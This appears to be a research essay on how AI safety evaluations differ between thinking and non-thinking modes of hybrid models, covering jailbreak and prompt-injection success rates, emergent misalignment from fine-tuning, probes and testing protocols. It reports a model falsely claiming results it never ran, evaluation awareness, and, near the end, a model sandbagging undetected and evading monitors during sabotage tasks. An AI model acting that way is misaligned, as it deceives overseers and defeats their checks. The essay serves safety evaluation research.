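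To test whether the heads matter, Yan and colleagues removed them with thinking off. The refusal signal at the empty block fell more than when they removed random heads, but the plotted result is a probe score, not a count of refusals. Zhu and colleagues found that in Qwen3-8B, blocking the heads that attend to the empty block moves activations most of the way toward thinking mode. The heads Yan and colleagues identified might therefore keep the model in non-thinking mode, and removing them might change refusal only as a side effect. Measuring both refusals and the amount of written reasoning after removing the heads would help show whether they affect refusal directly.

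The content of the reasoning clearly matters. Yang inserted an opening thought in which the model determines whether the request is safe, and AutoDAN's success rate against Qwen3-8B on AdvBench fell from 40.2% to zero with thinking on. But a model that refused every request would also reduce the rate to zero. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) suggests that current defences may mostly make models refuse more instead of helping them tell harmful requests from harmless ones. It also reports that models often decide early in their reasoning whether to refuse, as Yamaguchi and colleagues saw in the distilled Llama model.

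### Effects that persist in both modes

Some weaknesses remain large when thinking is turned on. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that Qwen3 with thinking on complied with 91.1% of harmful requests from AdvBench and 87.9% of those from HarmBench when they were wrapped in roleplay. The thinking runs had their own limit of 1,536 tokens for reasoning and answer together, so the paper presents this as evidence that the vulnerability persists, not as a measurement of what thinking does.

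The internal pattern also persisted, with a strong safety signal on the request and a much weaker one at the start of the assistant's turn. This may be less informative than it sounds, because both places can come before the mode marker in Qwen3's template, in which case the activations there would match whichever mode is used.

A subtler failure also appears in both modes. In the workplace threads that Pradhan and Goley used for their probes, one source sometimes backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 points wide from 2,400 accounts. An honest interval would be about 3.5 points wide. They measured how far the model's own estimate moved toward that source:

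$$\text{SPI} = \frac{m - o}{s - o}$$

Here $s$ is this source's figure, $o$ is the average of the others' figures, and $m$ is the model's final estimate. A value of 0 means the estimate equals the others' average, and 1 means it equals this source's figure.

The comparison covered Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, with about 1,900 trials per condition. When the source was alone in its view, impossible statistics moved each model almost as far as valid ones did, with a difference of at most 0.03 in either mode. Another table in the paper lists a difference of 0.08 for Sonnet in what looks like the same condition, so the 0.03 maximum is uncertain.

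The mode comparison also pools the subjects, so it can't show whether thinking helped in venture capital, where it was most likely to help. In that subject, the models nearly always spotted the flaw when they saw the claim alone, and with thinking on they discounted the flawed claim in the full thread. The source had 66% of the total influence on Sonnet's estimates when its statistics were valid and 44% when they were impossible. In marketing, the models rarely spotted the flaw even when they saw the claim alone, so thinking was less likely to help.

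The failure to check the numbers appeared in both modes, but the mode changed how much presentation mattered. In Qwen3-32B, describing a plausible method raised a source's influence by 0.24 with thinking and by 0.11 without, mostly because when it reasoned, the model gave less weight to claims with no method described. The differences for the Claude models were 0.05 or less.

*TrustMI* (2026) went further and changed a model's trust directly. It steers how much an assistant trusts its user, and one experiment ran the steering in both modes of Qwen3.5-9B on AgentHarm, this time with a set of matched harmless tasks. In both modes, steering toward more trust raised the harmful score and reduced refusals. Steering toward distrust had a side effect, which was much smaller with thinking on:

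| Score on harmless tasks | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 68.6% | 73.7% |
| Strong steering toward distrust | 54.0% | 68.7% |
| Loss | 14.6 points | 5.0 points |

This is close to the experiment still missing for refusal directions, and in one respect it is better controlled than usual. The steering acts on the user's turn but not on the reasoning, so a longer chain of thought doesn't mean more steered tokens. If the template puts the mode marker after the user's turn, as it does for Qwen3.5-4B, the model also starts from the same steered activations in both modes on a single-turn task, so the difference must arise later. The paper suggests that reasoning limits the damage. But the thinking runs could also use 16,000 tokens instead of 4,000, which might have helped if any of the non-thinking runs were cut off.

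### Hallucinations by type of error

An overall hallucination score can stay nearly the same while its component scores move in opposite directions. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tests models on small simulated worlds in which software can determine every correct answer. In the gridworlds, perceptual questions are about what is in view, while causal questions are about what will happen next, such as which tiles a flood will cover. In the chess tests, memory questions require the model to track a game without seeing the board.

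| Wrong answers | Sonnet 4.6, off | Sonnet 4.6, on | Opus 4.6, off | Opus 4.6, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, perceptual | 2.8% | 1.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Gridworld, causal | 19.7% | 24.0% | 20.1% | 25.2% |
| Gridworld, all | 7.2% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.4% |
| Chess, perceptual | 33.3% | 10.7% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Chess, causal | 49.0% | 44.0% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| Chess, memory | 31.3% | 8.3% | 29.2% | 2.1% |
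| Chess, all | 39.7% | 19.8% | 33.3% | 24.7% |

In the gridworlds, both Claude models read the scene more accurately with thinking but were worse at predicting what would happen in it. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a model makes predictions in a long chain of thought, it has more opportunities to invent plausible intermediate steps. But causal errors didn't increase in the other settings. In chess, both Claude models made slightly fewer causal errors with thinking, although with about 100 questions the change could easily be chance. GPT-5.4-mini's fell from 52% to 13%. On questions about long terminal sessions, Sonnet improved in every category as its reasoning budget grew.

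Models had 256 tokens for an answer, plus 16,000 for thinking when it was on, so a non-thinking model had little room to work through a problem in its answer, which Qwen3 often does. The unequal limits probably exaggerate the benefit of thinking in chess and the terminal tasks. They can't easily explain the gridworld result, where the non-thinking models made fewer causal errors.

The effect of reasoning differs again when the model should recognise that it can't answer. On terminal questions whose correct answer was that the evidence was inconclusive, GPT-5.5 did best with high reasoning, but did worse with low, medium or extra-high reasoning than with none. A test at one effort setting would have missed this. These benchmarks count false answers regardless of why the model gave them, so they can't be used to estimate deception, sycophancy or deliberate underperformance in either mode.

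### Comparisons between separately trained models

The gaps are larger when a study compares a thinking model with a separate instruct model. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were helping a real user, then measured how often the models concluded that they were being evaluated. Across two Qwen3 pairs and a Kimi-K2 pair, with 240 prompts per model, the thinking versions reached that conclusion 9.3 to 30.8 percentage points more often. They picked up on clues such as an "unusually structured specification", which the instruct versions tended to explain away.

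Baek and colleagues conclude that deeper reasoning makes models more likely to suspect a test. That may well be true, but the thinking model in each pair was trained separately, and that training could also have made it more suspicious even when it isn't reasoning. Running a hybrid model on the same 240 prompts in both modes would show how much the reasoning itself contributes.

Yang's paper shows how misleading such pairs can be. Under the GCG attack on AdvBench, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B gave harmful responses 39.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for its non-thinking counterpart, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The gap was 8.4 points in Qwen3-8B, which uses the same weights in both modes. Much of the larger gap could come from distillation, which Li and colleagues found tends to weaken safety.

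### Fine-tuning in one mode

Harmful behaviour trained in one mode can also appear in the other. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Thought Crime*, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models with thinking off, on harmful examples that contained no reasoning. When tested with thinking on, the models were broadly misaligned.

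A behaviour seen in one mode may not carry over to the other, or may be weaker there. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that emergent misalignment can depend on small details of the prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. Even the model trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers to standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time. But when a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, which resembled the training data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. Models given further training on up to 10,000 harmless examples also passed the standard test but failed when the prompt included the cue.

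None of these cues was a mode marker, but a marker could plausibly work the same way. If every harmful training example contains an empty thinking block, the model might learn to misbehave mainly after an empty block, and a test with thinking on would then understate the misbehaviour. Reasoning in the training data may also make a difference. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, a model learned to lie from examples whose prompts presented lying as acceptable. Including chains of thought in those examples reduced the conditional misalignment but didn't remove it.

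Harmless training data can also have effects of this kind. Yan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B separately on three sets of mathematics problems, and each set raised its rate of harmful responses by 9 to 12 points. They attribute the general pattern to reasoning, because harder problems increased harmful responses more on average across eight models. In Qwen3-4B, however, bare arithmetic with no chain of thought caused the largest rise, and the hardest set caused the smallest.

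The content of the reasoning had a stronger effect. Training on chains of thought that another model had edited to cut corners raised the rate by 22 points in Qwen3-4B and 21 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Training on chains edited to remove such habits lowered it by 6 and 2 points. The paper gives only one figure per model for each of these changes, so it doesn't show whether the increase was the same in both modes. To find out, researchers would need to fine-tune two copies of a hybrid model, one with thinking on and one with it off, then test each copy in both modes and compare its scores with the original model's.

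## What a safety evaluation in one mode leaves untested

Developers usually publish a new model's safety scores in a document called a system card. The mode a score describes depends on the test, and readers often have to look for it in a note under a table. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one set of weights but have different safeguards, treats the modes differently from one test to the next. For *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the versions released in ChatGPT in August, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and the capability tests at the highest.

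| Test | Setting for models with a choice | Separate scores by setting |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: harmful and benign requests | Thinking on and off, pooled | No |
| Anthropic: bias in question answering | Thinking off | No |
| Anthropic: malicious computer use | Thinking on and off, averaged | No |
| Anthropic: malicious use of Claude Code | Not stated | No |
| Anthropic: planted instructions, fixed attacks | Thinking on | No |
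| Anthropic: planted instructions in coding, adaptive attacks | Thinking on and off | Yes |
| Anthropic: covert side tasks | Thinking off, low effort, maximum effort | Yes |
| Anthropic: analysis of activations | Not stated | No |
| OpenAI: disallowed content, mental health | Lowest reasoning setting | No |
| OpenAI: dangerous capabilities | Maximum effort | No |

Where the table has "not stated", Anthropic may still have tested both modes.

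### What pooled scores can hide

Anthropic pools harmful-request results from both modes if users can choose between them, and reports thinking mode alone if they can't. Each model gets one number, but the difference between two models' numbers may partly reflect the modes they were tested in. Fable 5.1, which users can only run with thinking on, failed on 5.33% of single-turn harmful requests, compared with a pooled figure of 3.66% for Claude Opus 5. If both modes count equally in that figure, Opus 5's failure rate with thinking on could be anything from 0% to 7.3%, so we can't tell from these figures which model is safer in that mode.

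An average over the two modes is sometimes enough to compare models. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of malicious computer tasks, averaged over both modes. Neither mode's rate can exceed 100%, so the lower one must be at least 87.5%. Opus 5 therefore refused more often in each mode than Mythos 5.1, which refused 85.71%. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 84.68%, so its rate with thinking on could be anywhere from 69% to 100%.

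For the bias test, Anthropic turned thinking off wherever it could. On questions whose context supplies the answer, Mythos 5.1 was right 89.9% of the time with thinking on, and Opus 5 was right 82.1% of the time with thinking off. Mythos 5, which was right 84.1% of the time, is a fairer comparison for Mythos 5.1 because it also had thinking on.

### One attack tested in both modes

The card gives separate scores for a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Gray Swan, a security company, had an automated attacker make 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It ran the test with and without an extra safeguard Anthropic calls prompt injection probes, which inspect tool call results and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction.

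| Successful attempts | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, no probes | 2.68% | 3.61% |
| Opus 5, with probes | 0.39% | 0.42% |
| Sonnet 5, no probes | 0.30% | 0.15% |
| Sonnet 5, with probes | 0.09% | 0.20% |

For Opus 5, the probes cut successful attacks by 85% with thinking on and 88% with it off. This suggests that a deployed monitor can work about equally well in both modes, but it doesn't show that a probe's readings carry over. Anthropic's description fits either a classifier that reads activations or one that reads text. Attack success rates also don't measure how many false alarms the probes raised.

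Part of the difference between Opus 5's modes may also come from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety classifiers passed 57% of Opus 5's requests to Opus 4.8, which answered instead. In Fable 5.1's results, attacks succeeded 9.77% of the time when Opus 4.8 answered for it, but never in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Sonnet 5 had no such fallback, but its success counts are small. Out of 8,000 attempts per condition, about 24 succeeded with thinking on and 12 with it off. With the probes active, the order reversed, and about 7 succeeded with thinking on and 16 with it off. Even if every attempt were independent, it would take about 15,700 attempts per mode to reliably distinguish the first two rates, 0.30% and 0.15%.

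Earlier cards reported some results under the wrong mode. Gray Swan discovered that runs labelled "without thinking" for Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, because the requests left the thinking setting blank and Anthropic's default had changed. The new card corrects the results, but the mistake had already got past a professional evaluator and into published tables.

### Refusal and capability at opposite settings

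OpenAI tests safety at the lowest setting because that covers "the vast majority of usage", and tests capability at maximum effort to get an upper bound. Each choice is sensible on its own, but a reader who combines the two results can get a misleading picture of the risk. At effort level $e$, the chance that a harmful request gets an answer that works is

$$R(e) = h(e)\,c(e)$$

where $h(e)$ is the chance that the model gives a harmful answer and $c(e)$ is the chance that such an answer is good enough to use.

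Suppose $h$ is 4.5% at the lowest effort setting and 30.2% at the highest, the rates for Qwen3-32B on HarmBench with thinking off and on. Suppose $c$ is 10% at the lowest and 60% at the highest, which are made-up figures. The risk is then 0.45% at the lowest setting and 18% at the highest. Multiplying the low-effort $h$ by the high-effort $c$ gives 2.7%, which isn't the risk at either setting. For a model that refuses more when it reasons, the same calculation would overstate the risk at high effort.

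Paying ChatGPT users can choose the effort level with a slider, so OpenAI's low-effort safety scores don't cover all the settings they can use. In the card for the original GPT-5.6 release, OpenAI plotted performance as a curve across effort levels, and it could fill this gap by plotting refusal rates the same way.

A figure should at least be published with the setting it was measured in. For example, according to the news site Forkast, the evaluator Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. Because the effort level is stated, readers have no reason to assume the same rate at low effort.

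### Instruments without a named mode

Anthropic also examined the activations of Mythos 5.1 with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns an activation into a written description. In one coding session, the model wrote that one version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had run nothing. The tool's descriptions of the activations at those words included "never actually ran it in the session". In other transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested it had already decided before it began reasoning.

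Anthropic doesn't say which mode the model was in for this analysis, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The first pattern could occur in a direct answer, but the second requires written reasoning. The autoencoder's descriptions may also be less accurate in a mode that was rare in its training data.

The question matters in practice because developers now use activation classifiers in their products. OpenAI added them to GPT-5.6's safeguards to detect cyber abuse. Its description of the classifiers doesn't include the reasoning effort levels OpenAI used to fit them or set their thresholds.

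### Coverage as a grid

The safety team in the opening example fitted a probe and measured refusals with thinking off. Suppose it has since tested a steering vector in that mode too. The grid shows what the team knows about the model, assuming that the mode and effort markers come after the user's request.

| Setting | Harmful-answer rate | Probe on the request | Probe on the answer | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
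| Thinking off | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Thinking on, low effort | Untested | Same scores | Untested | Untested |
| Thinking on, high effort | Untested | Same scores | Untested | Untested |
| Model decides when to think | Untested | Same scores | Untested | Untested |

The team has tested four of the 16 cells, and the results for another three follow from causal attention. In a model like Gemma 4, whose marker comes before the request, those three would also be untested.

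Model version is a third dimension, and a new checkpoint makes every cell untested again, including the first row. Versions can be hard to keep apart because they may share a name. When OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT in August, the July version stayed in its coding tool, Codex. The August safety scores describe the ChatGPT version at its lowest setting, while Codex users were running the July version, possibly at high effort.

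Outside evaluators often see a model before training has finished. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests frontier models, recorded its observations of Claude Mythos 5.2 on September 23, using a snapshot it elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". Anthropic released the model on November 9 (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Further training can change one mode much more than the other, so evaluators need to record which snapshot they tested as well as which mode.

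Conditions other than mode can also change a score. Fable 5.1 failed on 5.33% of harmful requests through the API without a system prompt, but on 0.47% through claude.ai with its usual system prompt. A full grid would need the system prompt as a fourth dimension and, because of Anthropic's fallbacks, the model that actually answered as a fifth.

### Models that choose when to think

In the last row of the grid, the system chooses the mode. Ning and colleagues compare three ways to do this. A prompt can tell the model to choose, a router can sort requests by difficulty, or the model can start answering directly and switch to reasoning when its confidence seems low. In the third design, the reasoning follows a partial direct answer, so the context matches neither fixed mode, and the last row isn't simply a mixture of the others.

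Qwen3.5-9B averaged 47.6% over five mathematics, science and coding benchmarks when it chose its own mode, compared with 40.9% when it always reasoned and 42.4% when it never did. The prompt that lets the model choose may account for some of the gain. None of the five benchmarks measures safety, but the rate of harmful answers could also fall outside the range measured in the two fixed modes.

Running the same prompts in both fixed modes gives a range for the rate of harmful answers when the model chooses its mode. Suppose that whether a given prompt gets a harmful answer depends only on the mode. The rate is then at least the share of prompts with harmful answers in both modes, and at most the share with harmful answers in at least one. For rates of 4.5% with thinking off and 30.2% with it on, the range is 4.5% to 30.2% if every prompt that fails with thinking off also fails with it on.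 If no prompt fails in both modes, the range is 0% to 34.7%. The two overall rates are the same in either case, so evaluators should publish results for each prompt.

Wording can also affect the choice of mode. The router in Ning and colleagues' study sent about 60% of MATH500 problems to non-thinking mode because they looked easy. A harmful request in simple words might be sent there too, and an attacker could learn to write requests that the router sends to the weaker mode.

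### How the second mode changes the overall rate

If the mode is chosen independently of the request, the overall harmful-answer rate is a weighted average:

$$h = w\,h_T + (1-w)\,h_N$$

Here $h_T$ and $h_N$ are the rates with and without thinking, and $w$ is the share of harmful requests that reach the model in thinking mode. With the HarmBench rates and half of use in each mode,

$$h = 0.5 \times 30.2\% + 0.5 \times 4.5\% = 17.35\%$$

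That is nearly four times the 4.5% that a test with thinking off would suggest. Even a small share of thinking makes a difference:

| Share of harmful requests in thinking mode | Overall harmful-answer rate | Multiple of the non-thinking rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8% | 1.3 |
| 17.5% | 9.0% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 17.4% | 3.9 |
| 80% | 25.1% | 5.6 |

The weight $w$ has to be thinking mode's share of harmful requests, which may differ from its share of all use. If most people ask everyday questions with thinking off but would-be attackers turn it on for difficult technical help, $w$ could be 80% even if thinking mode handles little of the traffic. The rates also come from a benchmark of harmful requests, so 17% doesn't estimate how often ordinary users would see a harmful answer.

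### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose the true rates are 5% in one mode and 10% in the other. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is none. With separate prompts for each mode, the standard formula for the number per mode is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

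where $\bar p$ is the average of $p_1$ and $p_2$. Setting $p_1 = 0.05$ and $p_2 = 0.10$ gives about 435 prompts per mode, or 870 in total.

Using the same prompts in both modes can reduce this number. Some requests are easy to refuse and others are hard, and with separate sets, one mode might get more of the hard ones by chance. Pairing removes that source of noise. Only prompts whose outcome changes between modes then provide evidence of a difference. If $d$ is the share that change and $\delta$ is the difference between the rates, the number of prompts is about

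$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d-\delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

| Design | Prompts whose outcome changes | Different prompts | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompts | – | 870 | 870 |
| Same prompts, outcomes unrelated | 14% | 438 | 876 |
| Same prompts, outcomes related | 8% | 249 | 498 |
| Same prompts, outcomes as closely related as possible | 5% | 155 | 310 |

The last row is a rough guide because it relies on only about eight prompts changing outcome. Random sampling can also change an outcome between two runs in the same mode, which raises $d$. Repeating a small part of the test in one mode would show how often this happens.

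All these figures count independent prompts. Fifty rewordings of the same request provide much less information than 50 different requests. Gray Swan's 8,000 attempts per condition came from 40 scenarios. If outcomes within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, those attempts would provide about as much information as 383 independent ones, so the 0.93-point difference between Opus 5's modes could easily be chance.

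### A minimal protocol

A team that has an instrument and a safety score from one mode could extend them to the other as follows.

1. Set the mode explicitly, and log the mode that ran, the checkpoint and the model that answered.
2. Run the same behavioural test in both modes. Score the answer and the reasoning separately, and keep the result for each prompt.
3. Apply the old probe unchanged, with its old threshold. Report the AUROC, the false-alarm rate and the share of harmful cases caught. If all three hold up, the next two steps are unnecessary.
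4. If the AUROC has fallen, fit a new probe in the second mode. If that fails too, the problem may be the reading position or the amount of data.
5. If the AUROC has held but the error rates have moved, reset the threshold using harmless requests in the second mode, then check it on requests that played no part in setting it. With 1,000 harmless requests, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a margin of error of about 0.6 points.
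6. Repeat any steering or ablation in both modes with the same vector, layer and strength. Include an unsteered run and a random vector in each mode.
7. Repeat steps 2 and 3 after any further training or change to the chat template, even if it affected only one mode.

Step 5 may leave a team with two thresholds, and the monitor then needs the current mode as an input. Using the stricter threshold everywhere is simpler but can miss more harmful requests. In the earlier example where thinking raised every score by 1, separate thresholds would give 5% false alarms and catch 64% of harmful requests in each mode. If the team used the thinking-mode threshold in both, the probe would catch only 26% of harmful requests with thinking off.

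### Full coverage or a single mode

Testing everything quickly becomes a lot of work. Four settings, four kinds of finding and three checkpoints make 48 combinations to test, before varying system prompts or attacks. Li and colleagues needed 4.6 million API calls for a behavioural study of 32 models, which did not examine activations.

Adding a second mode to a safety evaluation takes fewer extra tokens when the team already tests with thinking on. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about 1.9 times as many tokens with full thinking as with none, and Seed-OSS-36B wrote about 15 times as many. Adding thinking to a non-thinking test could therefore take many times as many tokens as the original test. At those ratios, adding non-thinking to a thinking test would increase the total by only 53% for DeepSeek and 7% for Seed-OSS, so the extra tokens are a weak reason for a developer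 that already tests with thinking on to skip the other mode.

OpenAI's case for testing the most-used setting is strongest for accidental harm. If 95% of the relevant requests arrive with thinking off, the overall rate in the HarmBench example is 5.8%, close to the 4.5% in the non-thinking test. But a deliberate attacker can choose the mode, so the relevant rate is the 30.2% with thinking on. An attacker who tries each request in both modes would succeed at least 30.2% of the time, and up to 34.7% if no request succeeds in both.

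Testing only the riskiest mode would suit that threat, but a team must first find out which mode that is, because it varies with the model family and the type of attack. A pilot that runs the same few hundred prompts in both modes for each main type of attack would detect a difference as large as the one in Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues ran hybrid models under every attack in both modes and ranked models by their worst results. This is a cautious way to summarise the risk, but it gives hybrids more chances to produce a bad result than models with only one mode.

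Even if a probe passes testing in the mode with more harmful answers, its threshold may not work in the other mode. A team that deploys the probe as a monitor therefore needs to test it in every mode where it runs.

Monitoring a model's reasoning can become less effective from one version to the next, which matters because some developers might worry less about thinking mode when they have that safeguard. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected and sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks.

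When the budget is limited, it makes sense to run behavioural tests and deployed monitors in both modes first. Research probes and steering vectors can wait until someone plans to rely on them. For models with several effort levels, the lowest and highest are a good start, but at least one level in between is worth testing too, because scores don't always rise or fall steadily with effort, as GPT-5.5's hallucination results showed.
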